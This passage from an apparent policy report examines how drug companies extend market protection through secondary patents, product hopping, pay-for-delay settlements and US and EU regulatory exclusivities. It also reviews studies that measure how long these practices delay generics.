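| Myrbetriq (overactive bladder) | 5 | 5 years and 10 months |
| Eylea (eye disease) | 2 | 2 years and 7 months |
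| Latisse (eyelash growth) | 4 | 6 years and 7 months |
| Hetlioz (sleep disorder) | 3 | 12 years and 8 months |

These figures are upper limits because they leave out generics that launch at risk, and two generics of Myrbetriq have been on sale since 2024. For Latisse, Bonis and colleagues themselves say that the repeated suits delayed entry by about two years, from 2014 to 2016. Myrbetriq patients lost the lower prices that more competitors would have brought, but they did not go six years without a generic.

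The study also treats the later suits as largely meritless, which is too strong for Myrbetriq. In 2024 the Federal Circuit set aside the ruling against Astellas's second patent because the trial judge had relied on an argument that neither side had made. The study's four selected examples also can't show how common the strategy is. But continuations and other "child" patents now make up nearly half of all patents listed with the FDA, so many companies have the means to use it.

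### Whether the original is free to copy

*Fact Check* (2026), from C4IP, an advocacy group for strong patent rights, repeats the drug industry's argument that earlier patents still expire on time and leave the original drug free to copy. It adds that later patents protect real improvements, a claim with some independent support. In earlier work, Frakes and Wasserman checked whether the European Patent Office had allowed the same inventions that the American office had patented. The European office allowed secondary patents less often than primary ones, but the results suggested that much secondary patenting reflected meaningful innovation.

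Whether rivals can copy the original treatment once the first patent expires depends on what the later patents cover. The restless-legs patents on Mirapex did not stop generics for Parkinson's disease, but three later patents on Humira covered its original treatment schedule for rheumatoid arthritis. AbbVie obtained them in 2014 and 2015, although it had recommended that schedule, an injection every two weeks, since the drug's launch. A rival that wanted to copy the treatment at its original dose had to get past these three patents even after the patent on the antibody had expired.

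C4IP also says that data consistently refute the idea that companies can prolong a drug's exclusivity by manipulating the patent system. It cites the USPTO study, which rightly warns against simply counting patents. *Modification patents across multiple NDAs in pharmaceutical protections* similarly found that later patents added an average of 10.9 years on paper but a median of only 2.3 years in practice. But 2.3 years is still a delay, and Humira had no American competitor for 20 years after its approval.

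## Moving patients to a new version and paying rivals to wait

A drug company can protect its sales by patenting a new version of a drug and moving patients to it before copies of the old version arrive. If a rival challenges its patent, the company can also leave the drug unchanged and pay the rival to start selling its copy later.

### How a switch works

*The Innovation/Access Tradeoff, Part 1000* (Carrier, 2025) describes product hopping as changing a drug so that pharmacists can't substitute the generic, and encouraging doctors to prescribe the changed drug instead of the original. Some companies then withdraw the original. Forest Laboratories planned to do all three with Namenda, an Alzheimer's drug with sales of about $1.5 billion a year. The dates come from *State of New York v. Actavis* (2015), a Second Circuit appeals court ruling named after Forest's parent company.

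| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2004 | Forest launches Namenda IR, a tablet that patients take twice a day |
| June 2010 | The FDA approves Namenda XR, a once-daily capsule with the same ingredient and protection until 2029 |
| July 2013 | Forest starts selling XR at a discount and stops promoting IR |
| February 2014 | Forest announces that it will withdraw IR that August, a date it later moves to the autumn |
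| September 2014 | New York sues, and Forest suspends the withdrawal |
| 11 July 2015 | Generic makers may start selling copies of IR |

Generic IR came in tablets of 5 or 10 mg, while XR came in capsules of up to 28 mg. Nearly every state therefore barred pharmacists from filling XR prescriptions with the generic. Only four states, which together had less than 6% of the US population, might have allowed it.

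### Why the switch has to come first

Once pharmacists are dispensing generics of the old version, the company can win patients back only by persuading their doctors to prescribe the more expensive new version.

If the company moves patients first, the generic maker has to get them to switch back to the old version. Each patient needs a new prescription for that, and the doctor who would write it doesn't pay for the drug. Advertising to doctors makes little sense for a generic maker, because the pharmacist may fill the prescription with another firm's copy. One of Forest's executives told investors that after a forced switch it would be "very difficult for the generics then to reverse-commute back". Switching back was especially difficult with Namenda, because doctors and carers avoid changing the routine of someone with advanced Alzheimer's.

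Carrier (2019) told a House committee that switches do more harm when they happen before a generic goes on sale. In 2015 a judge rejected a claim over the antibiotic Doryx partly because generics were already on sale when its maker changed the product, and an appeals court upheld the decision the next year.

*Approvals and Timing of New Formulations of Novel Drugs* (Gupta, Morten and colleagues, 2022) followed 206 drugs that the FDA approved as tablets or capsules between 1995 and 2010. By the end of 2021, 65 of them had both a new version and a generic, and for 55 of those the new version came first. This is consistent with companies using new versions as a defence against generics, but it is weak evidence of motive. The median new version came 5.9 years before the generic, too early for a last-minute manoeuvre. Whatever its motive, a company also has less reason to improve a drug after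 generics have taken most of its sales.

### Soft and hard switches in court

In a soft switch, the company keeps selling the old version. AstraZeneca did this with the heartburn drug Prilosec, which had sales of $4 billion. It stopped promoting Prilosec and heavily advertised the new version, Nexium, to doctors. This gained it 13 more years of patent protection for a drug that Carrier considers almost identical. The pharmacy chain Walgreens and others sued, but a federal court dismissed the case in 2008. The judge reasoned that AstraZeneca had added a choice without taking any away, and left it to the market to decide which drug was better.

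Forest's plan to withdraw Namenda IR was a hard switch. In December 2014 a trial judge ordered the company to keep selling IR on the same terms until 30 days after generics could enter, and in May 2015 the Second Circuit upheld the order.

Forest's monopoly was lawful while the patents on IR lasted, so the question was whether it was trying to keep that monopoly by improper means. The judges accepted that new products usually benefit buyers, and that neither launching a product nor withdrawing one is illegal in itself. But a monopolist that does both breaks competition law if the combined effect is to coerce buyers and hold back rivals. The judges relied on a 1979 case about Kodak's launch of a new camera and film together. Kodak won, but the court warned that the outcome might have been different if Kodak had stopped making film for older cameras.

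While both versions of Namenda were on sale, patients and doctors could choose between the once-daily capsule (XR) and a cheaper generic of the older version (IR). Withdrawing IR would have removed that choice, because no other drug of its type was available. The ruling therefore didn't depend on whether XR was the better product.

The judges rejected Forest's argument that it was only stopping generic makers from free-riding on its work, because states had passed their substitution laws to have pharmacists dispense generics once protection ended. They also rejected its claim that its patents allowed what it did. Each patent gave a temporary monopoly on one drug, they said, and Forest had no right to use the newer drug's patent to prolong protection for both. They dismissed the company's other business reasons as pretexts, citing its chief executive's remark about trying to "put up barriers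 or obstacles" to generics.

Two trial courts had already let similar claims go ahead. One case concerned Abbott, which had withdrawn older versions of its cholesterol drug TriCor. The other concerned Reckitt, which moved patients taking Suboxone, a treatment for opioid dependence, from tablets to a film that dissolves under the tongue. Buyers accused Reckitt of inventing safety concerns about the tablets and announcing that it would withdraw them in order to speed up the switch.

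Carrier thinks courts are too lenient towards soft switches. He argues that leaving the choice to the market works badly when the doctor chooses and an insurer pays. Shepherd (2019), however, warned Congress that a broad or vague law against switching could reduce innovation and increase health care spending. Lawyers at Freshfields still regard withdrawing or restricting the old product as especially risky. Edgeworth Economics' *Product Hopping* reports that buyers have also accused Teva of discontinuing products close to patent expiry in favour of slightly changed ones.

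### How much of the market a switch keeps

Forest expected 30% of IR users to move to XR voluntarily before generics arrived, and 80 to 100% to move if it withdrew IR. The last column of the table assumes that patients who moved would stay on XR and that generics would take 80 to 90% of the remaining patients, a common loss for a brand-name drug.

| Strategy | Users moved before generics | Users Forest keeps after six months |
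|---|---|---|
| No switch | None | 10–20% |
| Soft switch | 30% | 37–44% |
| Hard switch | 80–100% | 82–100% |

These are forecasts, and the court order prevented anyone from testing the last one. The trial judge found, using Forest's own data, that the hard switch would have cost patients almost $300 million and insurers almost $1.4 billion.

A soft switch can work much better than Forest expected. In 2014 Teva introduced a version of its multiple sclerosis drug Copaxone that patients inject three times a week instead of daily, and kept the daily one on sale. A generic of the daily version arrived in June 2015. *Estimating Costs of Market Exclusivity Extensions For 4 Top-Selling Prescription Drugs* (Hong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared monthly spending just before and after generic entry. Spending by commercial insurers fell to 60% of its earlier level for the arthritis drug Celebrex,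 but rose to 113% for Copaxone. Spending on Copaxone did not change in Medicare, the public programme for older people. *Effect of generic glatiramer acetate on spending and use of drugs* (2020) found that the generic made little difference to prices or use in Medicaid, which covers people on low incomes.

The brand dominated until late 2017, when generics of the three-times-weekly version arrived. Prices then fell by 47 to 64%, Physician's Weekly reports, and quarterly spending on the drug fell from $962 million in 2015 to $508 million in 2019. The switch probably gained Teva a good part of those two years, but not necessarily all of them, because a second company also began selling copies of the daily version in 2017, and two generic makers usually lower prices more than one.

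Judges can apply the legal distinction between soft and hard switches without deciding whether a new drug is better, but it permits any switch that leaves the old version on sale, even one that keeps most of the market, as Copaxone's did. The R Street Institute (2021) cites an estimate that five large switches cost the US health system $4.7 billion a year.

### Whether the new versions help patients

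Some new versions do help patients. Three injections a week are easier to live with than seven, and people are more likely to keep taking a drug when they need fewer doses. It is harder to tell how often the improvement justifies the price.

Gupta and colleagues found that companies had brought out new versions of 58% of drugs with peak sales of at least $1 billion a year, but 28% of the others. Drugs that the FDA had approved early because they met a serious need were also more likely to get a new version. Three other measures of a drug's medical value, including whether it was the first of its kind, made no clear difference. Companies therefore seem to give more weight to sales than to medical importance. But Gupta and colleagues rated the original drugs, not the new versions, so their results don't show how many of the changes were worthwhile. They also cite an estimate that Medicare and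 Medicaid could have saved up to $2.6 billion in 2017 by replacing slow-release drugs with comparable generics of the ordinary versions.

Switching can also delay improvements that patients would want. Forest waited three years after approval to sell the once-daily Namenda. *Purdue's development of abuse-deterrent formulation opioids as a response to market competition* uses company documents to trace a longer delay. When a court ruled against its OxyContin patents in 2004, Purdue began working on a version of the painkiller that was harder to abuse. It gave the project a lower priority after winning its appeal in 2006, and held back the new version until regulatory changes meant its release could keep generics off the market. According to the study, such versions have limited public health value, so patients may have lost little in that case.

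### Why a payment suits both sides

Before the switch, Forest had settled its patent lawsuits by allowing ten generic makers to sell Namenda IR three months before the drug's protection ended. Settlements like this can benefit buyers. They can harm buyers when the brand-name company also pays the generic maker, which may accept a later entry date in return.

Suppose a drug earns its maker $100 million a year without competition. After a generic arrives, the brand-name company earns $40 million a year and the generic maker $20 million. A year's delay is worth $60 million to the brand-name company and costs the generic maker $20 million, so both gain if the first pays the second any amount between those two sums. Such a deal is possible whenever the monopoly profit exceeds the two companies' combined profit under competition, here $60 million. Buyers would have kept the other $40 million through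 lower prices, but they have no say in the settlement.

Now suppose the patent has five years left and each side has an even chance of winning in court. The table ignores legal costs and interest.

| Outcome | Brand's profit | Generic maker's profit | Years of competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, on average | $350 million | $50 million | 2.5 |
| Settlement without payment, entry after 2.5 years | $350 million | $50 million | 2.5 |
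| Settlement with $60 million payment, entry after 4 years | $380 million | $80 million | 1 |
| Settlement with $100 million payment, entry at expiry | $400 million | $100 million | 0 |

When the companies settle without a payment, the agreed date for generic entry reflects the strength of the patent, so even odds of winning in court put it halfway through the remaining term. A payment lets both companies earn more by choosing a later date. The brand-name company could pay the generic maker almost $150 million to stay off the market for all five years and still come out ahead, and the generic maker would earn only $100 million by winning the case.

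### The first challenger's 180 days

American law rewards only the first generic maker to challenge a listed patent, which makes a brand-name company less likely to run out of money paying challengers. The first challenger gets 180 days in which the FDA may not approve later challengers' copies. With only one generic on sale, its price stays fairly high, and the period can be worth several hundred million dollars to its maker.

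The 180 days begin when the first challenger starts selling. If it agrees to wait, the period does not begin, and later challengers may have to wait too. Since 2003 the first challenger can forfeit its exclusivity, for example by failing to launch after another company has defeated the patent in court. But a later challenger usually faces its own lawsuit and 30-month stay, and if it wins, it opens the market to every other generic maker without getting an exclusive period itself. A settlement with the first challenger therefore removes the company with the most to gain from fighting the patent, which is usually also the closest to launching.

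The exclusivity also lets the brand-name company compensate the challenger without paying cash. The company may sell its own unbranded version during the 180 days, which reduces the challenger's income. A promise not to do so is a common form of compensation.

### FTC v. Actavis

Solvay sold AndroGel, a testosterone gel, and patented it in 2003. Actavis, then called Watson, was the first to apply to sell a generic. The FDA approved the generic in 2006, but Actavis agreed that year to keep it off the market until 31 August 2015, 65 months before the patent expired. Solvay agreed to pay Actavis an estimated $19–30 million a year for nine years, and two other companies $72 million in total. The companies said the payments were for services such as promoting AndroGel to doctors. The FTC said those services were worth little and sued.

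An appeals court threw out the case because a valid patent would have kept the generics out for even longer. The Supreme Court revived it by five votes to three in *FTC v. Actavis, Inc.* (2013). Justice Breyer wrote that only a valid patent lets its owner exclude copies, and the patent suit was about whether Solvay's patent was valid. By paying to end that suit, Solvay might have been buying protection it would otherwise have lost.

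The majority told judges to weigh the effects of such payments case by case, looking at the size of the payment, the legal costs it saved and the value of any services in return. It rejected the FTC's request to presume the payments illegal, which would have required companies to justify each one. Judges normally need not decide whether a patent was valid, because a large unexplained payment suggests that the patent's owner doubted its validity. The owner of a very valuable patent might pay a lot to avoid even a small risk of competition, but Breyer reasoned that removing that risk is the relevant harm.

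Chief Justice Roberts, dissenting, said that a patent's scope should decide the matter. He argued that Solvay had gained nothing beyond what its patent gave it, because it had paid rivals to respect the patent and had let them enter the market five years before it expired. He expected the ruling to discourage settlements. His argument depends on treating the patent as valid until a court says otherwise. On that view, the $100 million payment in the example above would be harmless, even though buyers lose an average of two and a half years of competition.

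### Settlements since 2013

Carrier reports that anticompetitive settlements have become less common since the Supreme Court's ruling, citing FTC figures for 2017. Companies can still settle by agreeing only on a date for generic entry, as the Court said they could. Disputes are now about what counts as a payment. In one case, AbbVie supplied a generic maker with a different drug at an unusually low price, and a trial judge held that this was not a payment for delay. In a case against the generic maker Impax, an FTC judge gave the company credit for entering before the patents expired.

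Carrier uses both decisions to argue for a stricter law, but both were later reversed. An appeals court revived the claim against AbbVie in 2020. The FTC's commissioners overruled their own judge in 2019, and an appeals court upheld them in 2021. These reversals suggest that the 2013 ruling is stronger than he implies, though each dispute took years. The 2013 ruling helped Humira buyers less, because the judges saw no payment in AbbVie's settlements. Bills against anticompetitive drug practices were still pending in October 2026, according to the R Street Institute's *Patent Thickets, Product Hops, and Skinny Labels* (2026).

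The companies' best defence is that many settlements let generics in before the patent expires, whereas a generic maker that loses in court must wait until expiry. This is a good argument when there is no payment, because the challenger has every reason to push for an early date. When there is a payment, an early date shows little about whether the settlement helps buyers. In the third row of the table, the generic enters a year before expiry, yet buyers wait 18 months longer than the odds in court would justify.

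AndroGel's generics were to wait about nine of the fourteen and a half years left on the patent, or roughly 62%. On the assumptions of the example, two companies settling without a payment would choose that date if they gave the patent a 62% chance of surviving. If Solvay paid for part of the wait, the companies thought the patent's chance was lower than 62%.

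## Exclusivity granted by drug regulators

A company that pays a rival to delay a competing product is usually protecting a patent that might fail in court. Regulatory exclusivity does not carry this risk, because there is no patent for the rival to challenge. Nobody may sell a medicine without approval, so a regulator can keep a copy off the market by refusing the application.

Colchicine, which doctors have used against gout for centuries, shows how valuable regulatory exclusivity can be. Several American companies sold it cheaply without formal approval. URL Pharma ran trials and won approval for its version, Colcrys, in July 2009. The ingredient was too old to patent, but the law gave the company three years of exclusivity for gout attacks and seven for familial Mediterranean fever, a rare inherited disease. URL Pharma then raised the price from 9 cents a pill to $4.85, as Aaron Kesselheim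 and Daniel Solomon reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2010. Later in 2010, the FDA told the makers of unapproved versions to stop.

### Data exclusivity and market exclusivity

Hickey and Ward distinguish two kinds of exclusivity, though they warn that writers use the terms loosely. Data exclusivity stops a rival from relying on the originator's trials, but the rival may still apply for approval if it runs its own. Market exclusivity stops the regulator from approving the same drug for the same use, even if the rival has run its own trials.

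The two often have the same effect, because repeating the trials costs so much. Data exclusivity brings back, for a fixed number of years, the situation before 1984, when a copy of a newer drug required full trials and few companies would pay for them.

Time is as much of an obstacle as money. A rival that started its own trials the day the original went on sale, and took the average six years, would finish after a five-year exclusivity had ended. It might work faster, since it would know the right dose and not have to pay for failed candidates. But it would have little time to earn its money back, because other companies could sell copies without full trials as soon as the exclusivity ended.

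Repeating trials also burdens the people who take part. Suppose the originator tested its drug on 1,000 patients and gave half of them a placebo. A rival that repeated the trial would withhold an effective treatment from 500 people, which research ethics normally forbids unless there is real doubt about which treatment is better. The rival could instead compare its copy with the original, so that every patient was treated. But showing that two drugs work equally well usually takes more patients than showing that one beats a placebo, and the volunteers would still be taking risks to answer a question the regulator had already settled.

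Supporters of data exclusivity argue that companies would run fewer trials if rivals could use the results immediately. World Trade Organization agreements also require members to give drug test data some protection. But a law can require rivals to compensate a company for its data instead of repeating the tests. American pesticide law, for example, gives a company ten years of exclusive use of its test data. For some years after that, other applicants may rely on the data if they compensate the company, and an arbitrator sets the amount if they cannot agree.

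### The American periods

WTO rules require members to treat patented inventions in all fields alike, which makes it hard to offer better patents for one kind of drug. Exclusivities give Congress a more flexible way to reward particular work, as the Congressional Research Service (2013) explained. By 2017 the FDA had to enforce 16 of them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulatory Exclusivity Reform in the 115th Congress*. One gives 180 days of exclusivity to the first generic maker that challenges a patent. The table shows the main periods for originators.

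| What earns the period | Length | What the FDA may not do |
|---|---|---|
| A new chemical entity, meaning an active ingredient it has never approved | 5 years | Accept an application that relies on the originator's data |
| New clinical studies that were essential for approving a change to a drug | 3 years | Approve a copy of the changed drug that relies on those studies |
| Approval for a rare disease (orphan drug) | 7 years | Approve the same drug for the same disease, even with new trials |
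| A new biological drug | 12 years | Approve a biosimilar, or accept an application for one in the first 4 years |
| Studies in children that the FDA requested | 6 months, added to other protection | Approve a copy until the added time is over |

These periods start when the FDA approves the drug or the change, so slow trials do not shorten them and the company needs no equivalent of patent term restoration. The company also does not have to persuade an examiner that it has invented anything. According to the FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions on Patents and Exclusivity*, the agency does not send a letter announcing the exclusivity and only posts the period in the Orange Book.

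During the five-year period, the FDA may not accept a generic maker's application, so the time needed for review extends the protection in practice. A generic maker that challenges a listed patent may apply after four years, but if the patent's owner then sues, the stay on approval can last until seven and a half years after the original drug's approval. The three-year period blocks only approval, so the FDA may review a copy during it and have its decision ready for the day the period ends.

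The three-year period covers only the change that earned it, such as a new use or formulation, and copies of the older version may still come to market. It still makes product switching more useful, because a company that moves patients to a new version can keep copies of that version off the market for three years without a patent. To qualify, the company must have run or paid for new clinical trials, and a study of how well the body absorbs the new version does not count.

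Congress was stricter with biological drugs. A new dose, device or use does not earn the originator another 12 years of exclusivity. The FDA has not taken a formal position on whether this exclusivity also blocks a rival that runs its own full set of trials. Hickey and Ward read its 2018 guidance as a sign that it may not.

### Stacking several periods on one drug

A company can hold several of these exclusivities at once, but most of them overlap. Suppose the FDA approves a drug with a new active ingredient for a rare blood disease on 1 March 2027. The company filed its patent on the ingredient on 1 October 2016. On 1 June 2031 the FDA also approves the drug for arthritis on the basis of new trials, and later that year the company completes the studies in children that the agency had requested.

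| Protection | Starts | Would end | Ends with the added six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chemical entity | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2032 | 1 September 2032 |
| Orphan drug, for the blood disease | 1 March 2027 | 1 March 2034 | 1 September 2034 |
| New clinical studies, for arthritis | 1 June 2031 | 1 June 2034 | 1 December 2034 |
| Patent on the ingredient | 1 October 2016 (filing) | 1 October 2036 | 1 April 2037 |

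The four exclusivities total 15 and a half years, but the last ends only seven years and nine months after approval, before the patent expires. If the patent holds up, the company gains only the final six months from its exclusivities, for testing the drug in children.

If a rival defeats the patent, the exclusivities still reserve the blood-disease market for the company until September 2034 and the arthritis market until December 2034. Exclusivity is therefore most valuable for a drug that has weak patents or that spent so long in trials that little patent time remains.

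### Six months for testing a drug in children

Congress created the paediatric extension in 1997 because companies had tested few medicines in children, and doctors often had to guess the dose. The extension comes close to a fair trade, since the company has to do useful work to earn it. The company qualifies by completing the studies the FDA asks for, even if they show that the drug does not work in children, which is sensible because doctors need to know that too.

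The value of the six-month extension for studying a drug in children has little to do with the cost of the studies. The extension applies to every patent and exclusivity the company holds on the active ingredient, so its value depends mostly on sales to adults. If a generic would cut a company's profit on a drug from $100 million a year to $40 million, six more months are worth $30 million. For a drug with ten times the profit, they are worth $300 million, although the studies may cost the same.

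In *JAMA* in 2007, Jennifer Li and colleagues estimated that returns on nine drugs, after the cost of the trials, ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million. In *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2018, Michael Sinha and colleagues studied 54 drugs that had earned the extension between 2007 and 2012. The trials cost a median of $36.4 million per drug, and the median net return, for the drugs with financial data, was $176 million. At those medians, a government could have paid for the trials itself for about a fifth of the companies' net return.

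Children benefited from some of the studies that companies submitted for the extension. Studies of the epilepsy drug gabapentin showed that three- and four-year-olds need a higher dose for their weight than older children do. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reviewed 253 studies submitted between 1998 and 2004, and reported in *JAMA* in 2006 that about half had led to positive changes in the drug's label. Only 45% had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, where doctors would be most likely to see the details.

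The six months can only extend existing protection, so a company gets no extension for studying an old drug whose patents and exclusivities have run out, even if children need it. Companies also have little reason to hurry, because studies finished just before a patent expires get the same six months as studies finished at launch.

The extension got companies to do research they had neglected, but at a price well above what the research cost. Since 2003, Congress has also let the FDA require paediatric studies of many new drugs, which makes it harder to argue that children would go without the research if the reward were smaller.

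### A new period for each rare disease

In 1983 Congress offered seven years of market exclusivity for rare-disease drugs, because a drug for a few thousand patients may never earn back its cost. A drug generally qualifies if it treats a disease that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States. A drug for a more common disease can also qualify if the company has no reasonable prospect of recovering its costs from American sales.

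The limit of 200,000 patients applies to each disease separately, so a company can earn a separate seven years of exclusivity for each rare disease, even if the drug already sells widely for common ones. Kaiser Health News, an American health news service, reported in 2017 that more than 70 of about 450 drugs with orphan approvals, including Humira, had first been sold for common conditions.

These additional periods usually lengthen protection less than their number suggests, because each one covers a single disease. The FDA approved Humira for uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, in June 2016, and the orphan exclusivity for that use ran until June 2023. But Amgen started selling its biosimilar in January 2023, with uveitis left off the label. The patent settlement had kept Amgen off the market until then.

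The better criticism is that the reward may be unnecessary. A successful drug has already passed its safety tests and found a market, so testing it in one more disease is less risky than developing a new drug. Patients with the rare disease still benefit from a proper trial, and it is hard to know how many of these trials companies would have run without the seven years of exclusivity. One useful safeguard in the law is that the FDA may approve a rival if the holder cannot supply enough of the drug.

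### Europe makes part of the term conditional

The EU's existing scheme is simpler and mostly automatic. According to the law firm CMS, a generic maker may not rely on the originator's trials until eight years after the drug's first authorisation in the EU. For the next two years, regulators may approve the copy, but its maker may not sell it. The originator gets an eleventh year if, within the first eight, it wins approval for a new use that offers a significant clinical benefit over existing treatments.

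Exclusivity for new strengths, dosage forms and uses runs from the first authorisation, so a company cannot restart the ten years by turning a tablet into a capsule. In the United States, a company may earn three years of exclusivity for such a change if it needs new trials.

In 2023 the European Commission proposed cutting data protection from eight years to six, followed by two years of market protection. Companies could have earned extra protection by meeting certain conditions. The industry warned that the cut would stifle innovation. The European Parliament preferred seven and a half years of data protection, and national governments wanted to keep eight. The final compromise largely followed the governments' position, according to Crowell & Moring's *The New EU “Pharma Package”* (2026).

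| | Existing rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection | 8 years | 8 years |
| Automatic market protection | 2 years | 1 year |
| Extra year for unmet need, or for how the company tests and files | None | 1 year |
| Extra year for a significant new use | 1 year | 1 year |
| Antibiotic voucher | None | 1 year |
| Automatic total | 10 years | 9 years |
| Maximum | 11 years | 11 years, or 12 with a voucher |

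A company can earn the first extra year by showing that its drug meets an unmet medical need. This means that the drug treats a life-threatening or severely debilitating disease that has no authorised medicine, or that it clearly improves on the available treatments. Otherwise the drug must contain a new active substance and satisfy two of three conditions:

- The trials compare it with an existing treatment, following the regulator's scientific advice.
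- The company applies in the EU first, or within 90 days of applying elsewhere.
- The company runs its efficacy trials in more than one EU country.

A company may skip the comparison only if it can justify why one would be impossible or inappropriate. This condition could be the most useful to patients, since doctors cannot learn from a placebo trial whether a new drug is better than the one they already prescribe. The other two conditions mainly reward companies for bringing their drugs and research to Europe.

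Because companies know the conditions in advance, the extra year can influence how they design their trials, which a retroactive extension can't do. But most companies may find it easy to apply in the EU within 90 days and run trials in two countries with a comparison drug. If nearly all of them earn the extra year, the usual term will be ten years again. The Commission does not have to report on how the system worked until ten years after it starts to apply.

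The EU voucher gives a company that develops a priority antibiotic an extra year of exclusivity, which it can use on another drug or sell to another company. American law instead adds five years to the antibiotic's own exclusivities, but extra years on the antibiotic itself would be worth little because doctors try to use new antibiotics sparingly. Patients and insurers who pay for the other drug bear the cost of the EU voucher. The Council of the EU's *'Pharma package'* (2025) says that lawmakers limited this cost by barring the voucher's use on drugs with annual sales above €490 million.

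A company also loses market protection in a member state if it refuses that state's request to supply a medicine, according to Science Business. This is a stronger sanction than a fine because it lets in the competition the company wants to avoid. But the final text requires only "best efforts", as the industry lawyer Maarten Meulenbelt points out in Pharmaceutical Online's *The EU Overhauls Pharma Laws*, so the sanction's force will depend on how governments apply it.

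The EU reform gives orphan drugs nine years of market exclusivity, with up to two more for "breakthrough" medicines, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU medicine rules promise access boost but raise industry tensions* (2026). The general period was previously ten years.

National governments adopted the package in September 2026, and Parliament gave final approval on 25 November. The package was published on 3 December and enters into force on 23 December, but most of the rules will apply only from December 2028, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026), an announcement by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines.

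Drugs already authorised keep the old terms, and so do those whose makers apply before the new rules take effect. Unlike the 1998 copyright act, the reform changes the term only for future applicants. A company that applies just before the change in December 2028 will get ten automatic years, while one that applies just after it will start with nine.

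## How many years these practices add

Patents, exclusivities, new versions and settlements overlap on the same drug, so adding up the time each could provide greatly overstates the total. Researchers have instead counted the patents on a drug, counted the years until the last one expires, or measured when the first generic arrives. These methods give very different answers, even for the same drugs.

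The clearest comparison comes from Charu Gupta (2023), in *One product, many patents*, who studied 431 drugs with new active ingredients, approved in the United States between 1985 and 2010. (She is not the Gupta who studied new formulations.)

| Measured from launch until | Average |
|---|---|
| The primary patent or five-year exclusivity ends, whichever is later | 10.9 years |
| The first generic goes on sale | 13.1 years |
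| The last patent or exclusivity ends | 17.6 years |

Later rights added 6.7 years of protection, measured by expiry dates, but generics arrived 2.2 years after the main protection ended. The true average delay is somewhat longer, because Gupta left out drugs that still had no generic.

Later patents may not have caused all of that delay. An earlier version of the paper, Gupta (2021), examined 75 drugs that had no later protection and whose generics did not come early. For 46 of them, the first generic still arrived after the month in which the main protection ended. No legal barrier remained, so generic makers were presumably unsure that the market was worth entering.

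### Counting patents

The number of patents per drug has risen sharply. Hemphill and Sampat found a median of one listed patent for drugs approved from 1985 to 1987 and seven for those approved from 2012 to 2014. Frakes and Wasserman counted about six times as many patents per drug for biologics as for chemical drugs. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Orange Book, which lists patents on chemical drugs, leaves out manufacturing patents, and the count for biologics includes pending applications. Without its manufacturing patents, the average biologic would still have about 17, compared with about four for a chemical drug.

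A company's patent count doesn't show which patents a rival has to get past. Durvasula and Ouellette, in *Beyond the Pharmaceutical Patent Arms Race*, found that companies let nearly half of Orange Book patents lapse early by not paying the renewal fees. For a large company, these fees total only $14,470 over a patent's life.

The best-known counts come from I-MAK, a group that campaigns for wider access to medicines and publishes a database of patents on the ten top-selling drugs. In 2022 Adam Mossoff, writing for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, called I-MAK's data unreliable. Senator Thom Tillis then asked the group to explain its sources and methods. I-MAK replied that it had explained its method clearly in its report and stood by its findings.

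Frakes and Wasserman partly agree with the critics. They found that I-MAK's database includes patents that a biosimilar would not necessarily infringe, such as those on uses the FDA has not approved. The database is therefore too broad for studying delay, though it may still be a fair list of what a company owns. Horrow and colleagues' count for six top-selling biologics has the same problem because it used I-MAK's data. But Frakes and Wasserman still found large thickets after excluding such patents from their own database, with more than 20 patents on about 36% of biologics.

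### Timing the first generic

Chemical drugs now have more patents, but Durvasula and Ouellette found that the average time before a generic arrives has stayed roughly constant for four decades. They describe an arms race in which companies collect more patents and generic makers challenge more of them. The share of drugs that faced at least one challenge rose from 22% for those approved from 1985 to 1987 to 55% for those approved from 2000 to 2002.

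Singulair, an asthma drug approved in 1998, had one patent, and a generic went on sale the day it expired, about 14 years after approval. Esbriet, a pulmonary fibrosis drug approved in 2014, had 20 patents that together would have protected it for almost 19 years, but a generic maker challenged them and began selling its copy after eight.

Morris and Kresh's study for the University of Akron covers 131 chemical drugs that were among the top sellers of 2012. On average, these drugs had an effective term of 13.35 years, although their last patents and exclusivities ran for 19.14 years. The number of patents on a drug had no significant correlation with its effective term. Morris and Kresh also found approval letters for the first generics of 87 drugs. In 26 of these, the generic maker had challenged the last patent to expire and the patent's owner had not sued.

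One study concludes that evergreening does not stop generics, partly because the effective term ran only 1.61 years past the protections that companies had listed by two months after approval. But this measure counts every patent listed by then as original protection, including secondary patents, so the 1.61 years leaves out any time those patents add. Hemphill and Sampat found that companies file secondary patents an average of seven years before a drug's approval, so many of them are probably on the list from the start.

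Feldman reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Patent Term Extensions and the Last Man Standing*. She followed 236 top-selling drugs that made up a large part of federal health spending in 2019. Of the drugs with a patent term extension, 91% kept their monopoly well after the extension ended, most often because of secondary patents. The average monopoly lasted 18.4 years for drugs with an extension and 19.7 years for those without. In her reading of the Hatch-Waxman Act, Congress expected most important new drugs to have a monopoly of no more than 14 years.

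Feldman's averages are at least five years longer than Morris and Kresh's. Both samples favour long monopolies, because a drug that loses its market early drops off the list of top sellers. But Morris and Kresh looked at their drugs 12 years after the sales that put them on the list, while Feldman published only four years after the spending she used. Many of her drugs probably had no generic yet, so any end date for them has to be a forecast, and dates forecast from patent expiry tend to be too late.

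The patent office's 2024 study of 25 medicines is too small to give a reliable average, but its results ranged from about three to 16 years, so an average is a poor guide to any single drug.

### What one more patent adds

Patents may delay generics even though the number of patents on a drug is not correlated with the delay. Companies take out more patents on their most valuable drugs, which are also the ones that generic makers most want to copy. A valuable drug may therefore have many patents and still get a generic early, even if each patent held the generic back.

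Gupta's simplest calculation gives the same result as Morris and Kresh's. Each additional secondary patent was associated with less than half a month of extra time before a generic entered the market, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. When she controlled for the drug's type, approval year and market size, the figure rose to 1.7 months.

Gupta then used differences between patent examiners to get closer to an experiment. Within a technical field, the patent office assigns applications to examiners more or less at random, and some examiners grant many more patents than others. A company assigned a lenient examiner is therefore more likely to receive its patent, however valuable the drug. Gupta measured each examiner's leniency from their decisions on other drug applications. An application's chance of success rose by 5.7 percentage points when its examiner's grant rate was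 ten points higher.

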